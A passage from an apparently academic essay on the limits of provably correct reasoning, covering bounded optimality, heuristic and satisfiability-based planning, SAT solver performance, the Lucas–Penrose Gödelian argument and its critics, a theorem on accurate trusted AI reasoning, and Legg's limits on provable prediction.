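Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a more definite standard. They thought satisficing was useful for describing real decision-makers but gave designers no general guidance. They compared four standards of rationality:

- *Perfect rationality* means taking the best available action at every instant. Choosing takes time, so nothing can do this outside trivial environments.
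- *Calculative rationality* means eventually finding the action that was best when deliberation began. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality* means finding the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. Working out what is worth thinking about also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision.
- *Bounded optimality* means running the best program that the machine can run.

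For the last of these, let V(*l*, M, E) be the average score that machine M gets in environment E when it runs program *l*. Then *l* is bounded-optimal if V(*l*, M, E) ≥ V(*l*′, M, E) for every program *l*′ that M can run. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every minute until a parcel arrives. One program spends 20 minutes finding the shortest route, which takes 30 minutes to drive. Another finds a 35-minute route in one second. The second program scores about 15 points more.

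A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be bounded-optimal. Intractability can't rule out such a program, but it can limit how well the program does. A bounded-optimal planner may also fail on many tasks, because the guarantee covers its average performance and not each answer.

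Somebody still has to find the program, the same objection Rich and colleagues made to evolved shortcuts. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as their example. They also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it matches the best one when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. They don't offer a method for finding the best program for a machine as complex as a brain.

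### Planning by ignoring what actions destroy

Many modern planners search in the way Newell and Simon described. Their most successful heuristic relies on the fact that planning takes polynomial time when actions have no delete lists and only positive preconditions. A planner can ignore a task's delete lists (a simplification called the *delete relaxation*), quickly solve the easier task, and use the solution's length to estimate the distance to the goal.

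Suppose towns A, B and C lie along a road in that order. A truck is at A, a parcel is at C, and the goal is to bring the parcel to A. The truck can drive between neighbouring towns and load or unload the parcel. The shortest plan has six actions: drive to B, drive to C, load, drive to B, drive to A, unload.

Driving from A to B normally deletes the fact "truck at A". In the relaxed task that fact remains true, so the truck is in effect in both towns at once. The planner first works out which new facts it can reach in each round:

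- *Start:* truck at A, parcel at C
- *Round 1:* truck at B
- *Round 2:* truck at C
- *Round 3:* parcel in truck
- *Round 4:* parcel at A, parcel at B

It then works backwards from the goal. Unloading the parcel at A requires it to be in the truck, and loading it requires the truck to be at C, which takes two drives. The relaxed plan therefore has four actions, two fewer than the real plan, because the truck never has to drive back.

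*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of the states it has found and always continues from the one with the lowest estimate. In the delivery task, it goes through these states:

| Truck | Parcel | Estimate | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 4 | 6 |
| B | C | 4 | 5 |
| C | C | 4 | 4 |
| C | In truck | 3 | 3 |
| B | In truck | 2 | 2 |
| A | In truck | 1 | 1 |
| A | A | 0 | 0 |

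When the loaded truck is at B, the planner could also unload the parcel there. The estimate would then be 3, compared with 1 after driving to A, so the search never pursues unloading at B. The estimate doesn't improve while the empty truck drives to C. Here the truck has nowhere else to go, but on a larger plateau with many branches the estimate would not guide the search.

The relaxation can also hide a *dead end*, a state from which the goal is unreachable. Suppose each drive uses one unit of fuel and the truck has three. The real task needs four drives, so it is impossible. In the relaxed task, fuel never runs out, so the first estimate is still 4. The planner can't detect the dead end from the estimates until the loaded truck is stuck at B with an empty tank.

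Greedy best-first search still has some guarantees. Every plan it returns is valid, and because it stores the states it has found, it eventually finds a plan if one exists. But the plan may be much longer than necessary, and the search may take exponential time.

### Where the relaxation guides well

Jörg Hoffmann, who built the planner Fast Forward (FF) around this heuristic, later investigated why it works. In *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2005), he analysed 30 standard planning domains. He assumed that each estimate was the length of the shortest relaxed plan, which real planners approximate because computing it is NP-hard. For each domain, he examined whether the estimates can miss dead ends and how many steps ahead a planner may have to look to find a state with a better estimate.

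He proved that with ideal estimates FF's search takes polynomial time in 12 of the 30 domains. These domains have no hidden dead ends, and there is a fixed limit on how far ahead the planner must look to find a better state. For example, if each state allows at most 100 actions and a better state is never more than two steps away, finding one takes at most about 10,000 trials. Each better state lowers the estimate by at least one, so the number of improvements can't exceed the starting estimate.

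Both sides can use this result. As supporters of heuristic search would expect, FF does well in these domains even though it wasn't designed for them and has no guarantee of speed for planning in general. A supporter of the tractable cognition thesis can reply that the domains are easy and that FF succeeds because its method happens to suit them.

### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced another approach, which turns the question "Is there a plan with *T* steps?" into a satisfiability problem. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment and for each action at each step. Its clauses ensure that:

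- the initial state holds at the beginning and the goal holds at the end;
- an action's preconditions hold when it begins and its effects hold afterwards;
- facts change only when an action changes them;
- exactly one action happens at each step.

The delivery task has 7 facts and 10 actions. With *T* = 6, there are seven moments and six steps, so the formula has 7 × 7 + 10 × 6 = 109 variables and about 6 × 10³² possible assignments. If a formula has no solution, the planner increases *T* and tries again, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Solving each formula is an NP problem, although planning in general is PSPACE-complete. However, a task that requires an exponentially long plan needs an exponentially large formula.

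Satisfiability solvers avoid trying most of the assignments. They begin with *propagation*, which fills in every value that the clauses force. At the first step of the delivery task, for example, the truck is at A and the parcel is at C, so propagation rules out every action except driving to B. When nothing more is forced, the solver guesses a value and propagates again.

The main advance of the late 1990s was *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). When a guess leads to a contradiction, a CDCL solver works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not *p*, or *q*", "not *p*, or *r*" and "not *q*, or not *r*". If the solver guesses that *p* is true, the first two clauses force *q* and *r* to be true, which contradicts the third. The solver then learns the clause "not *p*". A solver that doesn't learn clauses might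 repeat this mistake up to a million times if it had made 20 unrelated guesses beforehand.

CDCL solvers also tend to guess values first for variables involved in recent contradictions, and they often restart the search while keeping what they have learned. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, reports that solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared modern solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern ones, and found that better algorithms had contributed more to solvers' performance than better hardware.

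### Where random instances are hard

A large formula isn't necessarily hard to solve. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) looked for hard instances of several NP-complete problems by generating random ones. They found that the hard instances cluster at a *phase transition*, the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable instances. People also struggled at this threshold in Yadav and colleagues' experiments.

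For random 3-SAT formulas, the boundary is at about 4.27 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, nearly every formula has many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. With far more, nearly every formula is contradictory, and the contradictions appear after only a few guesses. Near the boundary, many assignments satisfy almost all the clauses, so a solver may make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

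Cheeseman and colleagues also hoped that phase transitions would help explain the difference between P and NP, but that idea hasn't held up well. Formulas with two options per clause are solvable in polynomial time, yet they too have a sharp transition, at one clause per variable. In *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, Gent and Walsh (1994) also found random formulas with few constraints, from the supposedly easy region, that were orders of magnitude harder than those in the middle of the transition.

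In 1996 Bylander found a similar pattern in random planning tasks. Simple, fast methods can show that most tasks with few actions have no plan, and can find a plan for most tasks with many actions. This was more encouraging than his hardness theorems from 1994. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen tested planners on harder random tasks, with an intermediate number of actions, and a satisfiability-based planner did better than two that used heuristic search.

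These studies show that hard instances of an NP-hard problem can be uncommon, but they don't establish that practical instances are easy, since those aren't random. Roads, warehouses and circuits have regularities that may help or hinder a solver.

### How many tasks planners solve

The International Planning Competition has compared general-purpose planners since 1998. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, reran 29 of its most successful entrants on identical modern hardware. They used 42 domains with 30 tasks in each, and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. These are five of the results:

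| Planner | Year | Main method | Tasks solved out of 1,260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBox | 1998 | Satisfiability | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | Delete relaxation | 537 |
| LAMA | 2011 | Delete relaxation and facts that every plan must achieve | 781 |
| Madagascar | 2014 | Satisfiability | 380 |
| Levitron | 2023 | Combination of two search-based planners | 953 |

The best planner solved about three-quarters of the tasks, which is good evidence that a method without a useful time guarantee can work in many domains. Every planner ran on the same hardware, so the improvement since 1998 comes from better algorithms. It is harder to say what the totals mean for everyday planning, because programs generated most of the tasks and researchers chose the 42 domains to test planners.

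The newest planners aren't best in every domain either. System R, a planner from 2000, solves all 30 tasks in one domain from 2008, while almost every other planner solves at most 20. Lequen and colleagues also found that SimPlanner, from 2002, solves about twice as many satellite-scheduling tasks as recent planners do. A heuristic that helps in most domains can be a poor choice in others.

### Shortest plans and puzzles

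Planners do less well when they have to find the best plan. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) gives results for seven new domains, several based on puzzles. The winner in optimal planning solved 77 tasks. Blind search, which uses no heuristic, solved 50, and half of the 24 entries solved fewer. Several of these solved no Rubik's Cube tasks, apparently because they couldn't handle actions whose effects depend on the situation, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to heuristics.

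Theory also gives a reason why good estimates may not be enough. The standard method for finding a shortest plan, A* search, adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimated number remaining, and always continues from the state with the lowest total. Suppose each estimate is exactly one too low until the goal is reached. Every earlier state on any shortest plan then has a total below the true minimum, so A* must examine all of them to establish that no shorter plan exists. If a truck has to load 30 parcels in any order, these states include about a billion different sets of loaded parcels. Helmert and Röger proved in 2008 that nearly perfect estimates still lead to exponential searches in several standard domains, including some in which a specialised algorithm finds shortest plans in polynomial time.

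Some puzzles are difficult even when any plan will do. In the satisficing part of the 2023 competition, planners earned up to one point per task, depending on the quality of their plans. The winner, Scorpion Maidu, scored 19.6 for fitting quantum circuits onto hardware but zero in Labyrinth, a board game in which the walls of a maze move. A planner that came near the bottom overall had the highest Labyrinth score, 14.1, so general planners can solve some of these tasks. Fišer and Pommerening note that even listing the concrete actions in Labyrinth tasks is often hard, and many planners must do this before they can start searching. In Slitherlink, a puzzle about drawing a closed loop on a grid, no planner scored more than six points.

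### Small formulas that defeat solvers

Theorists can prove that CDCL solvers take exponential time on some formulas, without assuming that P differs from NP. When a CDCL solver reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a proof by *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses to remove a variable. For example, resolution derives "*q*, or *r*" from "*p*, or *q*" and "not *p*, or *r*". If every resolution proof for a formula is exponentially long, the solver must take exponential time.

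The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. For 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A person can see by counting that the arrangement is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the principle grow exponentially with the number of holes.

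A puzzle that Newell and Simon discussed has the same effect on solvers. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the goal is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. This is impossible because the missing squares have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour. In the early 2000s, theorists proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for larger versions of this board.

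Newell and Simon used the puzzle to illustrate that a better representation can replace a hopeless search. The lower bounds support this point because they apply only to resolution. The pigeonhole principle has short proofs for a solver that can add inequalities. But Newell and Simon admitted that finding the right representation may itself require a search, and that they knew very little about that search.

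### Problems designed to be hard

Cryptography is a bigger problem for the view that practical instances are easy. A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method for conventional computers can recover them from their product in a reasonable time. A formula with a few million variables can encode the multiplication, and solving it would reveal the primes. Solvers handle many industrial formulas of that size, but they cannot solve this one in a reasonable time.

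Users pick a cipher's keys at random, so nearly all the keys must be hard to break, and worst-case hardness isn't enough. If today's ciphers are secure, people create hard instances of satisfiability every time they connect to a bank, so the claim that practical instances are usually easy is false for a very common kind of instance.

A defender can reply that cryptographers deliberately remove any pattern a program could use, and that Newell and Simon would expect search to fail without such patterns. Nobody designs errands or delivery routes to be hard. This is a good reply, but it makes the view depend on where problems come from, so researchers have to check it for each source separately.

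### Why solvers succeed on industrial formulas

According to Lipton's *SAT Solvers* (2009), Edmund Clarke and others said at a workshop that solvers easily handle all the satisfiability instances that arise naturally in practice. Clarke shared a Turing Award for methods of checking hardware designs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, have since tested how solvers scale on formulas from Clarke's field. For each of 766 hardware models, they asked whether the hardware could first go wrong after *K* steps, for each *K* from 1 to 100. The translation is much like the one for planning, with the fault as the goal. As the formulas grew, a CDCL solver's running time rose linearly for 333 models, faster than linearly but not exponentially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 were unclear.

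Solvers therefore scaled well on nearly four-fifths of the models, but not on all of them, so Clarke's claim was too strong. Clause learning clearly helped, since a solver without it scaled linearly on only 169 models and exponentially on 236. The scaling categories are rough because they come from fitting curves to at most 100 running times per model. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the simplification steps that solvers normally use.

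They then checked whether earlier explanations could separate the linear cases from the exponential ones. The ratio of clauses to variables was about the same in both, and so was the extent to which the formulas split into loosely connected clusters. Tree-width doesn't separate them either, because it stays bounded as *K* grows in every model. An algorithm designed to exploit it would therefore scale linearly on all of them, although the time per step could be enormous.

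In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) propose a new explanation. A *proofdoor* divides a contradictory formula into a series of chunks, each followed by a summary of everything the rest of the proof needs from the chunks so far. In a hardware formula, each chunk can be one time step. A solver that finds short summaries can work through the formula without going back.

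They prove that a formula with *n* variables has a resolution proof whose length is at most proportional to

*n* × 3^(*w*+*s*) × *k* × *c*.

Here *k* is the number of chunks, *c* is the largest number of clauses in a summary, and *w* measures how tangled each chunk is. Each clause in a summary depends on some clauses from the previous summary, and *s* is the largest number that any clause depends on. If *w* and *s* grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*, and *k* and *c* grow no faster than *n*, the proof has polynomial length.

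The experiments give this idea some support. Using one standard way of computing summaries, Zhang and colleagues completed the comparison for 133 linear models and 18 exponential ones. The solver worked out the summaries in order for 102 of the linear models (77%) and 7 of the exponential ones (39%). The comparison ran out of time for another 53 exponential models, so there is little evidence about hard cases.

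Even a complete theory of proofdoors would leave much unexplained. The theorem about solvers applies to an idealised solver that always makes helpful guesses. Real solvers guess using heuristics, and it isn't clear why those guesses are good so often, since finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard in general, even when one exists.

The way people write the formulas may be part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clauses of the linear formulas and the order of the variables within them. This doesn't change the formulas' logical difficulty, but the solver took more than eight times as long on average. The original order probably follows the layout and time steps of the hardware, which seems to help the solver. Other effects are still unexplained. For one model, the running time grows linearly when *K* is even and exponentially when *K* is odd.

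Predicting where a solver will fail is hard. Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious difference in form between the models that scaled linearly and those that scaled exponentially. Computing a good proofdoor is NP-hard, and Singh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every family of formulas, whether it has proofs of polynomial length. Engineers usually have to run the solver to find out whether a new kind of problem is easy for it.

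## The view that intelligence is not a provably correct procedure

Supporters of heuristic search accept methods without guarantees because such methods often work. A stronger view is that intelligent methods cannot have guarantees, because no machine could be both intelligent and infallible. Alan Turing presented this view in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing.

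### Turing's remark about infallibility

Turing (1947), in *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, answers an objection to intelligent machines. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection is that a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

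Turing called for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, and mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems come close to this claim, but they don't limit the intelligence of a machine that makes "no pretence at infallibility".

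A machine could test whether a formula is provable by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and outputting "provable" when it finds a proof. It would never be wrong, but if the formula had no proof, it would search for ever. If it instead stopped after an hour and output "unprovable", it would always answer, but it would be wrong whenever the shortest proof took more than an hour to find. If it output "don't know" at the deadline, it would never be wrong but would leave some formulas undecided. Because provability is undecidable, no machine can answer correctly for every formula.

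The theorem therefore allows a machine that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. Turing's remark rules out such a machine only if intelligence requires an answer every time. The objection he was addressing assumed that mathematicians eventually settle every formula, but nobody has shown that they do.

Turing also wanted machines to learn from experience by altering their own instructions. If the instructions changed beyond recognition and the machine still did worthwhile calculations, he thought one would have to call it intelligent. Nobody would have foreseen the program it ended up with, let alone checked it in advance. (A machine that changes its own instructions doesn't escape undecidability, because the original instructions and the rules for changing them together make up one program.)

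### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Others have used similar theorems to argue that minds are not machines at all. They usually start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) gives the theorem in its modern form. It covers any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. F is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

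Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that in effect means "F does not prove this sentence".

Suppose F proves G(F). Checking the proof is a finite calculation that F can reproduce, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof. This contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it doesn't prove G(F). G(F) is the statement that F doesn't prove G(F), so it is true.

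Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove that F is consistent. For example, standard set theory proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

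### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in a paper published in 1961 that whatever consistent machine someone proposes as a model of the mind, people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine can't prove. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version uses programs instead of formal systems:

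1. Suppose that an algorithm A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. A takes a program and an input, and halts only when it has established that the program runs for ever on that input.
2. Suppose mathematicians know that A is *sound*, meaning that it is never wrong about this.
3. Number all programs that take one input. One of them, program *k*, takes a number *n* and runs A on the question of whether program *n* runs for ever on input *n*.
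4. Give program *k* its own number as input. It now runs A on the question of whether this very computation runs for ever. If A halted, the computation would halt too, and A would be wrong. A is sound, so it never halts here.
5. The computation therefore runs for ever. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow this reasoning, but A never establishes the result.
6. A therefore doesn't contain all their methods, which contradicts step 1.

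Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. From this he infers that mathematical understanding isn't computation of any kind. Since he thinks the brain obeys the laws of physics, he expects those laws to include something no computer can simulate, and he looks for it in a future version of quantum mechanics.

### The critics' alternative

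Even if mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm, they might still use an unsound one, or a sound one that they can't know to be sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, admits that these are logical possibilities but finds them implausible. He also remarks that none of the nine disputes his narrower conclusion about knowably sound algorithms.

If that conclusion is right and mathematical thinking is computation, then mathematicians run an algorithm that they can't prove correct. The critics' alternative to Penrose's view therefore implies that intelligence runs on an unprovable algorithm. Neither Penrose nor his critics believe that mathematicians' ability comes entirely from a procedure that mathematicians know to be sound.

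The claim is only that a mathematician cannot use her own methods to prove that those methods, taken together, are sound. Somebody with stronger axioms might prove the same algorithm sound, just as set theory proves Peano arithmetic consistent. Her individual proofs may also be good, since she can check each line without knowing what program her brain runs.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has whole-number solutions. If the mind were a sound machine, its Gödel sentence would correspond to an equation with no solutions, and no human could ever prove that it had none. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos's warning that even Gödel's either-or conclusion doesn't follow directly from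 the theorem, because it is unclear what it means for a machine to represent a mind.

### Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam made the best-known objection in 1960. Suppose a machine T can prove exactly what some mathematician can prove. Gödel's reasoning gives her only the conditional statement "if T is consistent, then T's Gödel sentence is true", and T can prove that too. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, she would have to prove that T is consistent, which she is unlikely to be able to do if T is as complicated as a person.

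Penrose replies that the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. Mathematicians who trust their methods must believe those methods are sound, so if T contains the methods, they should believe T is consistent. He adds that he means the methods shared by the mathematical community, and that these are much less likely to be hidden from everyone than one person's private algorithm.

This doesn't fully answer Putnam. A mathematician can trust whatever she accepts as a proof and still fail to recognise a printout of several billion lines as a description of her own methods. In that case, she can't use her trust in her proofs to judge whether the printed program is consistent.

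Penrose also asks how a sound but unknowable algorithm could have arisen. It would have to settle questions that standard set theory can't, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He argues that natural selection could have favoured a general capacity for understanding, but not an algorithm like this. However, a general capacity for reasoning might also be an algorithm, and it could be useful for set theory without having evolved for it. To rule this out, Penrose has to rely on the Gödelian argument.

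Penrose reads Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, as suggesting that such an algorithm might arise from the bottom up and look nothing like a set of axioms. Penrose answers that anyone who knew the mechanisms that produced it could construct the corresponding formal system. But someone could construct that system without knowing that it is sound.

### Whether mistakes matter

Turing's own answer was that people make mistakes. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, gives two famous examples. Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Gottlob Frege tried to build set theory from principles that turned out to be inconsistent.

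Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle. Part of Kempe's work survived in the successful 1976 proof. Penrose also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse with it.

However, the ability to correct errors is a weaker property than soundness. A community may correct every mistake it notices and still always accept some false claims. Science also does not depend on everything mathematicians might accept. Feferman reports that all the mathematics used in science can apparently be formalised in a system no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic. An inconsistency in the more remote parts of set theory would therefore not undermine physics.

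Penrose concedes that it may seem reasonable to think of mathematicians as computational beings who strive for a non-computational ideal, then asks how they could come close to an ideal they can't compute. But heuristics often come close to a standard they can't guarantee, as when people draw nearly shortest tours through a set of points.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require mathematicians to know which algorithm they run. Chalmers considers it much more interesting than the first. A mathematician reasons as follows:

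- Suppose the system F contains all my methods, or "I am F" for short.
- My methods are sound, so F is sound. It stays sound if I add "I am F" to it as an extra assumption. Call the result F′.
- The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
- But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F", which F′ should also be able to do.
- This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The reasoning works for any F, so no formal system could contain all her methods.

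Chalmers objects to the assumption "my methods are sound" because he thinks certainty about one's own soundness leads to contradiction by itself. Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, derives such contradictions even for minds that aren't computers. Penrose replies that the problem disappears if one considers only statements of the form "this program never halts". He imagines an oracle that correctly judges every such statement. It can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because "the oracle is sound" isn't a statement of that form.

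However, the oracle isn't a computer, and the restriction doesn't help a computer. If F contains Peano arithmetic, then F is consistent if and only if every statement of this form that it proves is true. "F is consistent" is itself such a statement, because it means that a program searching F's proofs for a contradiction never halts. So if the mathematician is F, being certain of her own soundness amounts to proving something that F can't prove. Someone who believes that minds compute can keep that belief by denying that she can be certain. Penrose's oracle shows that a non-computational mind could be certain of its own soundness, but not that people are entitled to that certainty.

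Feferman, like Penrose, finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen his conviction. He corrects several technical errors in Penrose's book but doesn't think they undermine the argument. He objects that modelling mathematicians as theorem-generating machines misdescribes what they do. Mathematicians find proofs using insight, prior knowledge and heuristic reasoning, rather than by working through all possible proofs, and only a finished proof can, in principle, be checked mechanically.

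Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no mathematical argument against the computability of cognition is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. Penrose's conclusion is therefore far from established, though this isn't evidence that cognition is computable.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem applies the same kind of reasoning to AI systems without claiming that minds are more than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper published at the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, consider systems that may either answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

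- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. They prove it for checking programs, planning and finding routes through a network.

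In the simplest version, a system A that always finishes has to determine whether programs halt. As in Turing's proof about the halting problem, Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on its own code, then loops for ever if A outputs "it halts" and stops at once otherwise.

Either answer about whether the program halts would be wrong, so an accurate system A must abstain, and the program then halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that the program halts, although A can't give that answer. Retraining A to recognise this program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that consults the retrained system.

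The planning version translates a program into a planning task, much as the PSPACE-completeness proof for STRIPS does, except that the task may have infinitely many states. The system abstains on a task that has a short proof that the goal cannot be reached.

The version about networks is finite and limits how quickly A can answer. For any number *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that uses A to predict whether the program itself will run for more than *T* steps. If A answers yes, the program stops immediately. A quick yes would be wrong, so an accurate A must either abstain or take nearly *T* steps to answer. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program runs for more than *T* steps, even if *T* is 10³⁰.

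They extend the theorem to other properties of a program's behaviour, including whether it does something harmful, under conditions similar to those of Rice's theorem.

### How much depends on the definitions

The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, and she may have no proof of that. If A wrongly answers "it halts", the program loops, and everyone who trusted A is wrong about it too. A may also be able to prove "if A is accurate, this program halts", which is Putnam's point again. But A can't then answer "it halts", because the program would respond by looping. The human can safely give that answer because the program doesn't consult her.

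If people stopped trusting A, they would lose their proof, and this instance would no longer count against A. Whether A qualifies as a human-level reasoner can therefore depend on what people assume about it, even if A does not change.

Humans themselves might not meet the definition of human-level reasoning. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes and a program can predict her answers. One can then write the same kind of program with Alice in place of A. She can't correctly say that it halts, but Bob can prove that it does if he trusts her, and so can an AI system that trusts her. By this standard, Alice isn't a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aim to show only that there are instances people can solve and the system can't, not that human reasoning is superior.

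Loosening the accuracy requirement doesn't avoid the result. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that answer "halts" with a probability that must be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. If such a system always finishes, it must still abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. But the requirement applies to every program separately, so a system that is badly wrong about one program in a million fails it. The theorem therefore doesn't limit systems that are only reliable on average.

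### Ordinary tasks

In all these proofs, the hard case is built from the system that has to solve it. The shortest route for a delivery van, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the planner says about it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest that self-reference may become less artificial as AI systems become more general, which is plausible. An AI system might, for example, have to check software that calls it. It could abstain then and still be useful for checking other software.

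Turing's and Gödel's theorems therefore limit how far a procedure can cover *all* cases infallibly, but they don't show that ordinary tasks need unproven methods. (Legg's theorem, about prediction, is a separate argument for a conflict between power and provability.) A planner that uses breadth-first search, checks every plan it finds and reports "don't know" after ten minutes is accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, and a programmer can prove that it is. It may abstain on most large tasks because the search takes too long. A faster heuristic planner that checks its plans in the same way would be just as accurate.

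## The theorem that powerful predictors cannot be proven to work

A STRIPS planner starts with a correct list of what every action does, but a robot in unfamiliar surroundings must predict the effects of its actions from what has happened before. Most real planning therefore involves prediction, so limits on prediction also limit planning. In 2006 Shane Legg proved, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that sufficiently general predictors exist but that nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them.

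### Solomonoff induction

Legg was looking for a practical counterpart to *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to predict each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the symbols before it. The method considers every program that might be generating the sequence. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

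A simplified version that always follows the weighted majority makes at most *L* mistakes if a program of *L* bits generates the sequence. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and at least half of the remaining weight drops out whenever the majority is wrong. The program that generates the sequence never drops out, so the total never falls below that program's weight of 2⁻ᴸ. For a 1,000-bit program, this means at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

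No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can always tell which ones will. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that researchers treat it as a gold standard for learning despite this. A program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right probabilities, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that each estimate isn't guaranteed to be better than the last.

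Planning with Solomonoff induction is even harder. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses it to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that no program's estimates always converge on AIXI's choices, although a program's estimates can converge on choices that are nearly as good.

### Learning a sequence

Legg defines a *predictor* as a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a 0 or a 1, its prediction of the next symbol. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Nobody has to know when it reaches that point, and the predictor may use unlimited time and memory. Legg considers only infinite sequences that some program can generate.

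The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence or a program is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The binary digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is low. The complexity depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a fixed amount, so Legg's results hold up to a constant.

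P*ₙ* is the set of predictors that learn *every* sequence of complexity at most *n*. A member of P₁₀₀₀, for example, learns every sequence that a program of at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes) can generate.

A predictor can be much simpler than a sequence it learns. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg asked whether a simple predictor could learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

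### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

For any predictor *p*, a program can generate a sequence that *p* gets wrong at every step. At each step, the program runs *p* on the sequence so far, starting with the empty string, and outputs the opposite of *p*'s prediction.

Suppose *p* predicts 0 at first and after that predicts that the last symbol will repeat. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of *p*'s prediction, so the first symbol is 1. Now *p* predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0, and the whole sequence is 101010… This sequence is easy to learn, but *p* gets every symbol wrong.

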